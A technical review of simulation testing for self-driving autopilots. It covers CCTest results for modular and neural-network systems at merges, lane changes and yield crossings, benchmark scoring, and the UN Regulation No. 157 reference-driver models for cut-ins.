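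The arriving vehicle's behaviour mostly explains this. In all of these runs, the ego vehicle first stops at the edge of the main road. If the arriving vehicle starts between 90 and 155 metres away, it has time to shift sideways within its lane, steer around the ego vehicle and pass first. If it starts closer, it doesn't have time to do this, so it stops and lets the ego vehicle in. The verdict "safe progress" at 65 metres therefore depends on the arriving vehicle, which also runs Apollo, stopping when a human driver with priority might not.

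A search that assumes caution gives way to progress only once would report the wrong boundary. Suppose a tester starts with the two ends of the range, finds caution at 0 metres and progress at 320, and then keeps halving the interval. The next points are 160 and 80 metres (both progress), 40 and 60 (both caution), and 70 and 65 (both progress). After eight runs the boundary appears to lie between 60 and 65 metres, with progress everywhere above it. The search misses the stretch, more than 60 metres long, in which Apollo holds back.

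The 40-metre grid caught the reversal partly by luck. It has a point at 80 metres, inside a band at most 30 metres wide where Apollo goes ahead early. A grid with the same spacing but shifted by 20 metres would have tested 60, 100, 140 and 180 metres. The first three show caution and the last shows progress, so this grid would have missed the early band and shown a single change from caution to progress.

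Carla's autopilot has a much smaller reversal. When it merges from 10 metres per second with the front vehicle 10 metres past the merging point, it goes ahead at an arriving distance of 30.6 metres, holds back at 31.2 and 32.5, and goes ahead again from 33.1. A coarse grid would not reveal this reversal, and refinement found it only because it lies next to the main switch from caution to progress.

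Reversals matter more when one of the outcomes is dangerous. In Apollo's lane change from 15 metres per second, again with the front vehicle at 80 metres, the software fails at arriving distances of 65 to 80 metres. Between 85 and 160 metres the ego vehicle stays safely in its lane. The software fails again between 165 and 175 metres, and from 180 metres the ego vehicle gets stuck between the lanes. A tester who found the failures at 165 to 175 metres and assumed that the vehicle stays safely in its lane at all shorter distances would miss the failures at 65 to 80 metres.

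In a 2025 paper, Li and colleagues observe that most testing methods assume rationality. The Apollo results show why this matters in practice. Without that assumption, two neighbouring points with the same verdict provide little evidence about the distances between them, and a tester can be confident only of finding bands wider than the original grid spacing. Halving the spacing everywhere would find narrower bands, but it would roughly quadruple the number of runs when two distances vary.

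### Results for the three manoeuvres

Across these three manoeuvres and the crossing with traffic lights, Li and colleagues ran 14,506 test cases and counted 3,962 defects, or 27.31 per cent. The total includes 230 runs at traffic lights. They count every run with a bad verdict as a defect, so a single programming mistake can count many times. The next table gives the share of runs with a defect in each of the other three manoeuvres.

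| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Yield-sign crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 8 of 1,002 (0.8%) | 894 of 2,688 (33.3%) | 500 of 903 (55.4%) |
| Autoware | 176 of 979 (18.0%) | 0 of 381 (0%) | 329 of 849 (38.8%) |
| Carla | 102 of 1,137 (9.0%) | 209 of 1,191 (17.5%) | 432 of 910 (47.5%) |
| LGSVL | 495 of 1,569 (31.5%) | 179 of 1,707 (10.5%) | 558 of 960 (58.1%) |
| All four | 781 of 4,687 (16.7%) | 1,282 of 5,967 (21.5%) | 1,819 of 3,622 (50.2%) |

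In the merging tests, all the defects were accidents. Apollo had eight, each at a different front distance, and all with the ego vehicle starting from a standstill and the arriving vehicle 90 metres away. The ego vehicle waited, then pulled out just as the arriving vehicle reached the merging point, and hit it in the side. When the arriving vehicle was 85 metres away, the ego vehicle waited safely, and at 95 metres it merged safely.

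Autoware made the same mistake from a standstill, but at arriving distances of 205 to 215 metres. At 10 and 15 metres per second, it committed to the merge but then accelerated too little or stopped, and the arriving vehicle ran into its side or back. From 15 metres per second, these accidents occurred at arriving distances of 90 to 125 metres, on both sides of the critical value of 101.9 metres.

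Carla's autopilot made the opposite error. From a standstill, it pulled out when the arriving vehicle was only 14 to 28 metres away, although the critical value for this autopilot was 31.5 metres. LGSVL's autopilot did this too. It also failed when the front vehicle stood about 5 metres past the merging point, because the ego vehicle stopped at the edge of the main road and the arriving vehicle drove into it. When the ego vehicle started from a standstill, this happened even if the arriving vehicle started 320 metres away, so lack of room cannot explain it.

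Apollo's 894 lane-change defects consist of 667 software failures, 212 runs in which the ego vehicle blocked the road and 15 accidents. The software failed during the lane change, mainly because the autopilot could not find a workable plan. At higher speeds, a safe lane change required far more room than calculated. From 15 metres per second, Apollo succeeded only with the arriving vehicle at least 180 metres behind and the front vehicle at least 190 metres ahead, compared with calculated critical distances of 79.5 and 31.7 metres.

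All the accidents occurred at 10 metres per second with an arriving distance of 60 metres, well below the critical value of 89.6. Apollo had stayed safely in its lane at 55 metres and could have avoided the accidents by doing the same at 60.

Autoware never changed lanes in any of its 381 runs. Li and colleagues traced this to two parts of its software. While the vehicle is moving, Autoware plans such a shallow angle for the lane change that it would hit the vehicle ahead in its own lane, even one 54.3 metres away. It can plan a steeper angle if it slows to a stop, but then a second condition gets in the way. For an arriving vehicle with speed u and an ego vehicle with speed v, Autoware requires a distance of

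3u + u²/2 − v²/2

which amounts to three seconds of reaction time plus very gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared. With u at 22.2 metres per second and v at zero, the result is 313 metres. Even an arriving vehicle that starts 320 metres away uses up the spare 7 metres in a third of a second, long before the ego vehicle has come to a stop.

Carla's autopilot also stayed in its lane at 15 and 20 metres per second, and at lower speeds it moved across with too little room behind. LGSVL's autopilot had accidents at 15 and 20 metres per second because it slowed down before moving across, which made the manoeuvre take longer and let the arriving vehicle catch up. It would have avoided these accidents by keeping its speed.

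Crossing at a yield sign had the highest share of defects, but 1,598 of the 1,819 were rule violations without a collision. The accident rate was 6.1 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for merging and 6.8 per cent for lane changes.

The typical violation was to drive past the yield sign and then wait in the critical zone for the arriving vehicle to pass. In 960 runs, LGSVL's autopilot did this every time it waited. Apollo had no accidents, but when it started from a standstill, it entered the zone and waited there if the arriving vehicle was 120 to 240 metres away. When it started at 15 metres per second, it never crossed ahead of the arriving vehicle, even at a distance of 320 metres.

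How serious this is depends partly on the zone's length. The zone is 24 metres long, much longer than a traffic lane is wide, so two vehicles can both be inside it without being on a collision course. Li and colleagues count this as a potential accident, which is reasonable for a safety rule, but a shorter zone would have produced fewer violations from the same driving.

Autoware had eight accidents at the crossing because the ego vehicle set off, accelerated for a while, then braked and stopped where the two routes cross, too late for the arriving vehicle to stop. In all eight, the front vehicle was closer than its critical distance, so the ego vehicle should have waited at the sign.

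### Why 27 per cent is not a failure rate

The percentage of failed tests depends heavily on where the tests are, and refinement puts most of the extra tests next to the boundary. The percentage therefore doesn't mean that these autopilots fail in a quarter of the merges, lane changes and crossings they attempt.

In LGSVL's crossing at 10 metres per second, refinement doubled the share of runs with a defect only because it added tests where defects were likely. Of the 81 runs on the original 40-metre grid, 20 (25 per cent) have a defect, and none has an accident. Of the 180 runs in the complete set, 94 (52 per cent) have a defect, including 10 accidents. The autopilot and the manoeuvre are the same in both cases.

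It also counts the same fault repeatedly. Starting from a standstill with the front vehicle 5 metres past the merging point, LGSVL's autopilot collided at 29 arriving distances, because refinement elsewhere in the table kept adding new distances. All 29 accidents count towards the total, though they probably have one cause.

The combined percentages also give most weight to the autopilots with the most complicated results. Autoware's lane-change verdict never changed, so there was nothing to refine and it had only 381 runs. Apollo, whose verdicts changed often across the table, had 2,688. Giving each autopilot equal weight lowers the defect rate for lane changes from 21.5 to 15.3 per cent. Autoware cannot change lanes, but it has no recorded lane-change defects because safe caution never counts as a defect.

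The ego vehicle in these tests always starts with just enough room to stop, and a stationary vehicle often stands shortly beyond the merging point or crossing. Most real merges have neither feature, so to estimate a failure rate on the road, a tester would have to weight each configuration by how often it occurs (its exposure).

The share of defects is more useful for measuring how well a generator finds them. Li and colleagues report in *CCTest* that their program uncovers real defects more efficiently than existing tools. For a developer, though, the most valuable output is the location of each failure, because it shows which decision needs repair.

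### Are open-source autopilots a fair target?

Companies that operate driverless cars could object that their own autopilots are much better than these four. Two of them, Carla's and LGSVL's, come with simulators and were never meant for real cars. Their dynamics are unrealistic. LGSVL's autopilot can stop from 20 metres per second within 5 metres, an average deceleration of 40 metres per second squared, or about four times the acceleration of gravity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that results from unrealistic vehicles are of limited value.

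Apollo and Autoware are more serious systems, with braking and acceleration that real cars can achieve. The objection still partly applies to them, because a company can tune its software to one vehicle and one city and fix the faults it finds in its own tests.

In reply, Li and colleagues say that their findings agree with experience on real roads, and they cite a 2023 article by Mary Cummings on what self-driving cars reveal about the risks of AI. They think it very probable that other autopilots have the same weak point, the switch from caution to progress. But they tested no commercial autopilot, and general evidence of mistakes by driverless cars doesn't establish this specific weakness. Running the same sweep on a commercial autopilot would show whether it has the weakness, if its owner allowed the test.

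Li and colleagues also argue that a total of simulated miles is not convincing unless the company explains which real situations the miles cover. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had driven 10 billion miles in simulation by 2019. A failure that occurs only within a one-metre range of arriving distances may never come up in one car's simulated driving, but a large fleet that merges and crosses intersections many thousands of times a day could encounter it regularly.

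## Neural-network autopilots: repeated runs and failures on easier tests

A tester cannot look up the braking limits of a neural-network autopilot or trace a bad decision to one part of its software. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tests four such autopilots: InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. These research systems date from 2022 to 2024, and newer driving networks score much higher on standard benchmarks.

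MILE's network controls the accelerator, brake and steering directly. The other three plan a path that a conventional controller follows. They combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. LMDrive is built around a large language model, and InterFuser adds a safety module that adjusts the planned speed to nearby vehicles.

### Measured braking and low top speeds

InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive use the same controller settings, so one set of braking and acceleration measurements serves all three. Measurement was necessary because an autopilot may not brake at a constant rate. MILE, for example, needs 2.4 metres to stop from either 4 or 5 metres per second, although a car braking at a constant rate would need about 56 per cent more distance at the higher speed. Using a single distance for each speed assumes that the network brakes the same way every time.

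On an empty road, LMDrive and MILE reach 6.5 metres per second (23 km/h), InterFuser 5.0 and Transfuser 4.0. The ego vehicle therefore starts each test at 0 or 4 metres per second. The arriving vehicle runs the same autopilot, so it is just as slow. From 40 metres away, an arriving vehicle with InterFuser needs 8 seconds to reach the merging point. At 80 km/h, the speed used in the modular tests, a vehicle needs 1.8 seconds.

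Li and colleagues warn that low speeds can hide design flaws. If a network reacts half a second late, for example, the arriving vehicle comes 2.5 metres closer at InterFuser's top speed, but 11 metres closer at 80 km/h. They conclude that the networks and the four modular autopilots have similar overall failure rates, but the networks had much more time to decide.

### Why each test needs several runs

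Carla can produce different sensor data for the same traffic situation, so Li and colleagues ran every test case five times. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a paper on unreliable software tests, Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios run in Carla may give varying results because of unintended randomness in the simulator.

Randomness can also come from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift control program that assigns lifts differently on repeated runs, even though its simulator is repeatable.

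The main concern with a driving network is how much small differences in the sensor data affect its decisions. MILE received the same verdict in all five runs of every merging test, but InterFuser, tested in the same simulator, did not. Real cameras never record the same image twice either, so a network that changes its decision over such small differences would probably do so on the road too.

### Results for the three manoeuvres

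At merges, most accidents again occurred near the switch from caution to progress. The next table gives the results with the front vehicle at least 40 metres past the merging point. It omits isolated failures at longer arriving distances.

| Autopilot | Merge from a standstill | Merge from 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Waits up to 10 m, mixed verdicts at 11.3 m, goes ahead from 12.5 m | Some accidents at 4.2 and 5 m, nearly always at 7.5 m, goes ahead from 10 m |
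| MILE | Waits up to 7.5 m, always an accident at 10 m, goes ahead from 12.5 m | Waits up to 6.7 m, always an accident at 7.5 m, then goes ahead |
| Transfuser | Waits up to 5 m, accident in 61 of 65 runs at 10 m, goes ahead from 15 m | Waits up to 5 m, many accidents at 7.5 m, goes ahead from 10 m |
| LMDrive | Waits up to 20 m, mixed verdicts at 25 and 30 m, goes ahead from 35 m | Waits up to 12.5 m, goes ahead from 15 m |

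At a starting speed of 4 metres per second, InterFuser's critical arriving distance is 4.2 metres, so by the study's calculation it had enough room at 7.5 metres. It still had an accident in 64 of 65 runs at that distance, because it merged without leaving the arriving vehicle enough room to brake. LMDrive switched safely from the same starting speed but sometimes drove off the road after merging, which none of the modular autopilots did.

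In the lane-change tests, only InterFuser changed lanes. Most of its accidents happened when the arriving vehicle was 15 metres behind. This is less than the critical value of 19.2 metres, so InterFuser should have stayed in its lane. MILE and LMDrive could not change lanes even on an empty road. Transfuser can, but only if the stationary vehicle in its own lane is at least 45 metres ahead.

In the test, that vehicle stands 1.9 metres ahead, which is Transfuser's stopping distance from 4 metres per second. The formula allows 13.5 metres for the move. InterFuser completed the move from the same position, so it is possible in the simulator, but a real car could hardly steer around an obstacle that close. Li and colleagues call Transfuser overcautious here, but staying in the lane seems reasonable.

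None of the networks ever waited safely at the yield sign. When the arriving vehicle was at the edge of the critical zone, InterFuser and Transfuser still drove in and often hit it. When it was 5 to about 20 metres away, InterFuser, MILE and Transfuser usually crossed without a collision, but both vehicles were in the zone at the same time, which breaks a safety rule. From about 30 metres, they nearly always crossed safely if the front vehicle left them room. LMDrive often turned right instead of going straight on, and sometimes ended up on the pavement.

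### What a boundary means when verdicts are random

InterFuser's results varied across five identical tests of merging from a standstill, with the arriving vehicle 11.3 metres away and the front vehicle at 400 metres. InterFuser merged safely in two runs, waited safely in one, and drove into the arriving vehicle in another. In the fifth, the arriving vehicle drove into it.

Two accidents in five runs give an estimated accident probability of 40 per cent, but this estimate is very uncertain. The next table gives the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for each accident probability, assuming that the runs are independent.

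| Accidents in five runs | Compatible accident probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 52% |
| 1 | 0.5 to 72% |
| 2 | 5 to 85% |
| 5 | 48 to 100% |

Five safe runs are therefore weak evidence of safety. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the accident probability is below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 runs without an accident. A single accident in a solvable test proves that the autopilot can fail there.

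Combining similar test cases narrows the range for the accident probability. In 65 runs, the arriving vehicle was at 11.3 metres and the front vehicle was between 40 and 520 metres. InterFuser waited safely in 25 of them, merged safely in 21 and had an accident in 19. If the front vehicle's distance makes no difference, the estimated accident probability is 29 per cent, with a range of roughly 20 to 40. Each set of five runs had between zero and four accidents, a variation that chance alone could produce.

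An autopilot whose behaviour varies randomly between runs has no single distance at which it switches from waiting to going ahead. InterFuser waits at 10 metres and almost always merges safely at 12.5, and the probability of each verdict changes between those distances. A tester can still define a boundary, for instance as the distance at which the autopilot goes ahead in half of all runs. For safety, finding the range of distances where the accident probability exceeds a chosen limit is more useful.

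Interval refinement also becomes less reliable. A search that runs each point once would miss the accidents at 11.3 metres about 71 per cent of the time, and that single result would determine which half of the interval it searched next. Five runs at that point would reveal at least one accident about 82 per cent of the time.

### The same networks on the Carla Leaderboard

The Carla Leaderboard is a public benchmark in which an autopilot drives long routes through simulated towns. Li and colleagues ran the four networks on four sets of version 1.0 routes, and each network drove about 125 kilometres. Between 100 and 200 other vehicles start from a standstill at random positions, and Carla's built-in autopilot drives them. At certain points on the route, the program also triggers a dangerous situation, such as a pedestrian running across the road.

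The score for a route is

score = R × p₁ⁿ¹ × p₂ⁿ² × …

where R is the percentage of the route completed, and each type of incident has a penalty factor p, which counts once for each of its n occurrences. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. An autopilot that finishes the route but hits one car and runs two stop signs scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.80² = 38.4. One that drives perfectly and gets stuck halfway scores 50.

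| Set of routes | InterFuser | Transfuser | MILE | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town05 Long | 57.6 | 49.1 | 10.0 | 27.1 |
| Longest6 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| NEAT | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 41.5 |
| LangAuto | 76.9 | 73.7 | 57.0 | 31.3 |

Two autopilots can get the same score while driving very differently, because one that leaves the route early has less opportunity to crash. On Longest6, MILE completed 91 per cent of the average route with many incidents, while LMDrive completed only 24 per cent with few.

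The score also does not account for who was at fault in an accident or whether it was avoidable. The penalty is the same whether a pedestrian walks at constant speed into the side of the car or the car runs the pedestrian over. Transfuser came second on all four sets of routes, although it caused 37 of the 79 accidents in ordinary traffic that were a network's fault. The other three networks caused 14 each.

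Only one of the accidents in ordinary traffic happened at a merge, and MILE caused it. The Leaderboard does not adjust the other vehicles' positions and speeds to the ego vehicle, so two vehicles rarely reach a merging point together. Its special test for crossings without signals adds no vehicle, so each of the 130 times Town05 Long triggers it, the ego vehicle meets only whatever traffic happens to be there. CCTest, which places the arriving vehicle at chosen distances, found accidents for all four networks at both merges and yield-sign crossings.

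The Leaderboard, however, revealed faults that CCTest misses because they occur in easy situations. Networks left their lane on sharp bends and ran into the vehicle ahead. On Town05 Long, Transfuser ran 1.54 stop signs per kilometre. At red lights, InterFuser tended to stop in the middle of the road, well short of the junction, which sometimes made it run out of time. CCTest also did not detect that some networks ignore red lights.

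*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) looks for risky moments in a drive and searches for collisions around them. In one scenario, the search produced 39 collisions for InterFuser around moments selected by a risk forecast, compared with 8 around the moments when other road users were closest.

Companies seem to value tests near the limit. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods done with people from industry, practitioners rated CCTest highly because differences in performance are clearest in such tests.

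### Which autopilots are rational?

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues tested all eight autopilots to see whether passing a harder test meant passing easier ones too. They used pairs of arriving and front distances around the critical values. If an autopilot went ahead safely at one pair, they looked for failures or needless waiting at pairs where neither distance was shorter.

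The next table gives the breaches they recorded as a share of the test cases for that manoeuvre.

| Autopilot | Fails an easier test | Waits without need |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Lane change, 3.9% | Merge, 12.7% |
| Autoware, Carla, LGSVL | None recorded | None recorded |
| InterFuser | Merge, 1.7%; lane change, 3.8% | None recorded |
| MILE | Traffic lights, 7.3% | None recorded |
| Transfuser | Merge, 4.2% | None recorded |
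| LMDrive | Merge, 4.9% | None recorded |

Apollo and the four networks are therefore the five autopilots that Li and colleagues do not consider rational. An autopilot can also have no contradictory results because it fails consistently. LGSVL's autopilot, for example, broke a safety rule at traffic lights from every starting state, so it never passed a harder test there while failing an easier one.

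Some of the networks' breaches may be due to chance. The 2025 study of the networks lists five in InterFuser's merges, and in each, only one run in five ended in an accident. In merges from a standstill with the arriving vehicle 15 to 25 metres away and the front vehicle at least 40 metres away, InterFuser had 4 accidents in 195 runs, or about 2 per cent. If every test case in this range has that accident probability, InterFuser would pass all five runs of a given test case about 90 per cent of the time. A harder test with five passes and an easier one with a single accident could therefore be equally dangerous.

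MILE's only recorded breach, at traffic lights, also looks like a matter of chance. With the front vehicle at least 40 metres away, 20 of 65 runs broke a rule, with zero to three failures in each set of five. InterFuser's lane-change failures are harder to attribute to chance, because some of the easier tests ended in accidents in three of five runs.

Transfuser's breaches are the clearest. In merges from 4 metres per second with the arriving vehicle 10 to 30 metres away, it had accidents in 22 of 25 runs when the front vehicle stood 440 metres past the merging point, but was safe when that distance was 400 or 480 metres. Transfuser needs almost two minutes to cover 440 metres at its top speed, so the merge had gone well. The collisions happened when one vehicle failed to stop behind the other in the queue. Li and colleagues do not explain why this happened at 440 metres in particular.

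LMDrive also left the road more often when the front vehicle was far away. A longer front distance should make the test easier, but it also gives the ego vehicle more road on which to make a mistake. Ending the test soon after the merge would separate the two effects.

For autopilots with random verdicts, it would make sense to restate rationality as the requirement that an easier test must not have a higher accident probability than a harder one. Checking this takes far more than five runs when accidents are rare.

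Li and colleagues also tried adding a vehicle that should make no difference. LMDrive merged safely in front of an arriving vehicle 35 metres away. When they put a second vehicle behind the first, 45 metres from the merging point, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although it could still have merged safely in front of the first. A test with a single arriving vehicle therefore does not reliably show how LMDrive behaves in denser traffic.

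### Restarting a manoeuvre halfway through

Determinacy means that an autopilot that passes a test also passes when restarted from any intermediate state. This is different from repeatability, which means giving the same result every time. The Carla autopilot that crossed safely but crashed when restarted partway was repeatable, because its random seed was fixed, but not determinate.

For acceleration, Li and colleagues compare a single stretch of road with the same stretch in two parts. If AV(v, x) is the speed reached from speed v after accelerating over distance x, a determinate autopilot satisfies

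AV(v, x + y) = AV(AV(v, x), y)

The measurements for InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive do not follow this rule. From a standstill, the vehicle reaches 2.3 metres per second after 1 metre and 3.7 after 2 metres, so a vehicle that starts at 2.3 should reach 3.7 after 1 metre. But the measured speed after 1 metre is 2.9 when the vehicle starts at 2 metres per second and 3.7 when it starts at 3, so a vehicle that starts at 2.3 reaches only about 3.1. A vehicle that must cross a junction before another arrives therefore loses time whenever it restarts the manoeuvre.

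Li and colleagues conclude that, without rationality and determinacy, the available methods cannot provide strong safety guarantees. They ask developers to design autopilots with both properties in mind, but doubt that rationality can be guaranteed by design in a neural network. They mention a required reliability of around one failure in 100 million hours of operation.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) is similarly pessimistic and predicts that autonomous vehicles will not reach the level of assurance of traditional critical systems. A tester can still estimate a failure rate by random sampling without assuming either property, but this takes a very large number of runs because the result of one run cannot be used to infer the result of another.

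### Newer driving networks

Researchers now often use Bench2Drive, another benchmark in Carla, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. As *BLUE* (2026) explains, a route counts as a success only if the autopilot finishes it in time without a traffic violation, and merging and giving way have separate scores. For three older networks, *CLEAR* (2026) lists success rates of 27 to 29 per cent for merging and 40 to 50 per cent for giving way.

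Overall success rates have risen since then. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason before they act, lists six with rates between 40 and 58 per cent. A descendant of Transfuser reaches 72 per cent in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). That paper also notes that the routes are short and lie in towns the networks saw in training. LEAD, one of the strongest networks, reaches 82 per cent. Bench2Drive does not vary the distances in small steps, so these rates do not show whether the newer networks still have narrow accident bands at merges.

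General-purpose AI models are only beginning to drive. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four of them steer a real Toyota Corolla slowly around cones in a car park. Only GPT-6 Astra completed the course, on its second attempt.

Networks that score highly on benchmarks do less well on other hazards. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested LEAD and another recent network, SimLingo, on 100 routes with roadworks, pedestrians running into the road and people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. LEAD's success rate fell from 82 to 37 per cent and SimLingo's from 67 to 48. Both collided on more than 40 per cent of the routes.

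Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable by the time the hazard came into view. In one test on a stormy night, a child became visible to SimLingo 0.65 seconds before the car hit the child at 36 km/h. At that speed the car travels 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds but needs 7.7 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately at 6.5 m/s². A lower approach speed would have given it more time. LEAD saw the child 1.2 seconds before impact, alternated between braking and accelerating, and hit the child at 21 km/h. With steady braking it could probably have stopped in time.

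## Vehicles cutting in: the reference driver in UN Regulation No. 157

In the tests described so far, the ego vehicle chooses whether to enter another vehicle's path. When another vehicle cuts in, the ego vehicle can only respond. If it crashes, UN Regulation No. 157 offers a method for deciding whether a good driver would have avoided the collision.

### What the regulation covers

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive the car for long periods, mostly on motorways, because they are limited to roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. Their speed limit was originally 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes the regulation as the first global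 one for approving automated driving systems.

An approved system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For many cut-ins, a fixed rule defines which collisions the system must avoid. Where no specific rule applies, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. As guidance, an annex describes two computer models of such a driver and applies them to cut-ins, sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, and cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one.

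The regulation also limits the ego vehicle's lane changes, though less strictly than CCTest. A vehicle approaching from behind should be able to stay at least as far back as the ego vehicle travels in one second, without braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. The regulation allows it a reaction time of 0.4 seconds after the ego vehicle crosses the line, or 1.4 seconds if the ego vehicle has not detected it for long enough beforehand. With the ego vehicle at 20 metres per second, the approaching vehicle at 80 km/h and the shorter reaction time, the gap must be about 22 metres when the ego vehicle crosses the line. CCTest requires 59.5 metres for Apollo, because it leaves the approaching vehicle room to stop completely.

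UNECE makes a more pessimistic assumption than CCTest about vehicles out of sight. If the sensors detect nothing in the next lane, the ego vehicle must allow for a vehicle at the edge of their range travelling 30 km/h over the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. CCTest assumes that the unseen vehicle obeys the speed limit.

### How the reference driver responds

The first of the two driver models, performance model 1, can only brake. It responds to a cut-in as follows:

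1. Cars drift a little within their lanes, so the model ignores the other vehicle until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The model then takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before it starts to brake.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

The model brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. If it still hits the other vehicle, the cut-in counts as unpreventable.

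To find out which cut-ins a system must avoid, a tester runs the model over many combinations of these parameters:

- the ego vehicle's speed
- the other vehicle's speed
- the gap between the front of the ego vehicle and the rear of the other
- the sideways distance between them
- the other vehicle's sideways speed

The regulation includes charts of the results for ego speeds of 20 to 60 km/h. A tester can add further parameters, such as the slope of the road or how slippery it is.

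Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and a car 20 metres ahead in the next lane is travelling at 10. The car starts to move sideways at 1 metre per second. Both vehicles are 1.9 metres wide and are initially in the middle of lanes 3.5 metres wide.

The car has drifted 0.375 metres after 0.375 seconds. After further delays of 0.4 and 0.75 seconds, the model starts to brake at 1.525 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk by 15.25 metres to 4.75 metres. The model needs about 9.5 metres to match the car's speed, 5.5 while the braking builds up and 3.9 at full braking. It hits the car half a second after starting to brake, while still travelling about 8.4 metres per second (30 km/h) faster, so the cut-in counts as unpreventable.

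If the car starts 25 metres ahead instead, the ego vehicle slows to the same speed with about 0.3 metres to spare, and the cut-in is preventable. The limit is a starting gap of 15.25 + 9.47 = 24.7 metres.

This limit depends on small details of the model. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses a version in which the driver first releases the accelerator, which slows the car at 0.4 metres per second squared. If this deceleration lasts for the whole 0.75 seconds, the limit falls to about 24.1 metres.

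### Other standards for the same cut-in

The regulation's fixed rule for cut-ins measures the time to collision when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35

This is the time a vehicle needs if it reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at a constant 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. In the example, the tyre gets that far over the line after 1.1 seconds, when the gap has shrunk by 11 metres. The rule therefore applies to starting gaps of 22.8 metres or more, and in a narrow range of these the system must avoid a crash that would occur under performance model 1.

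For the rule to apply, the other vehicle must also keep its forward speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the tyre reaches the measuring point. In the example, a car that moves sideways faster than about 1.5 metres per second does not meet the visibility condition.

The annex's second driver model, the fuzzy safety model, responds earlier and more gradually. It has no zone in which drifting counts as harmless, so once the other vehicle moves towards the ego vehicle's lane, the model predicts whether their paths will conflict and rates the danger on two scales from 0 to 1. It brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared if the distance is merely too short for careful driving, and at up to 6 if a crash is imminent. Braking begins 0.75 seconds after the model detects the risk.

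The following table gives the smallest starting gap at which a collision is preventable under each standard, calculated from the regulation's formulas. The ego vehicle again travels at 20 metres per second, and the other vehicle moves sideways at 1 metre per second.

| Other vehicle's speed | Fuzzy safety model | Fixed cut-in rule | Performance model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 7.0 m | 9.3 m | 10.7 m |
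| 10 m/s | 18.1 m | 22.8 m | 24.7 m |
| 5 m/s | 33.5 m | 40.5 m | 42.1 m |

The fuzzy safety model brakes more gently than performance model 1 but avoids more collisions, because it starts braking almost 0.8 seconds sooner. A crash after a cut-in at 20 metres therefore counts as a failure of the autopilot under the fuzzy safety model, but not under the other two standards.

The order of the standards can also change. If the car moves sideways at only 0.5 metres per second, performance model 1 avoids a collision from a starting gap of 28.5 metres, while the fixed rule applies only from 33.8 metres. Timing in the model starts when the car leaves the middle of its lane, but under the rule it starts only when the tyre is over the line, which takes much longer at a low sideways speed.

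Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for careful driving, introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The paper argues that driving would be impossible if drivers had to allow for the very worst that others might do, so RSS uses reasonable worst-case assumptions. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, a vehicle that follows RSS brakes as soon as it is too close to the other vehicle both lengthways and sideways.

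RSS mainly defines who is to blame for a collision. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the ego vehicle is not responsible for a collision caused by another vehicle's reckless cut-in. The share of these collisions that an RSS vehicle avoids depends on the reaction time and braking rates the tester puts into the rules, so no single figure applies to RSS.

### The models compared with real drivers

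Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the regulation's two driver models on 38 real near-crashes. The recordings came from a US study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. In each case, a slower vehicle cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the recording, kept the ego vehicle at constant speed and let each model take over.

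With no reaction, 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a crash. Performance model 1 prevented 21 of these crashes (88 per cent), and the fuzzy safety model prevented all 24.

The sample is too small to give a reliable crash rate. Three crashes in 24 cut-ins are compatible with a rate of about 3 to 32 per cent in a larger sample of similar events. Real drivers had avoided all three crashes, so a model of a competent and careful driver should have avoided them too.

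The braking times are stronger evidence. Performance model 1 braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 cut-ins in which it braked, and the median difference over all 34 was half a second. All three of its crashes involved a vehicle moving sideways quickly. A human driver can respond to the urgency of such a cut-in, but the model's built-in delays are the same every time.

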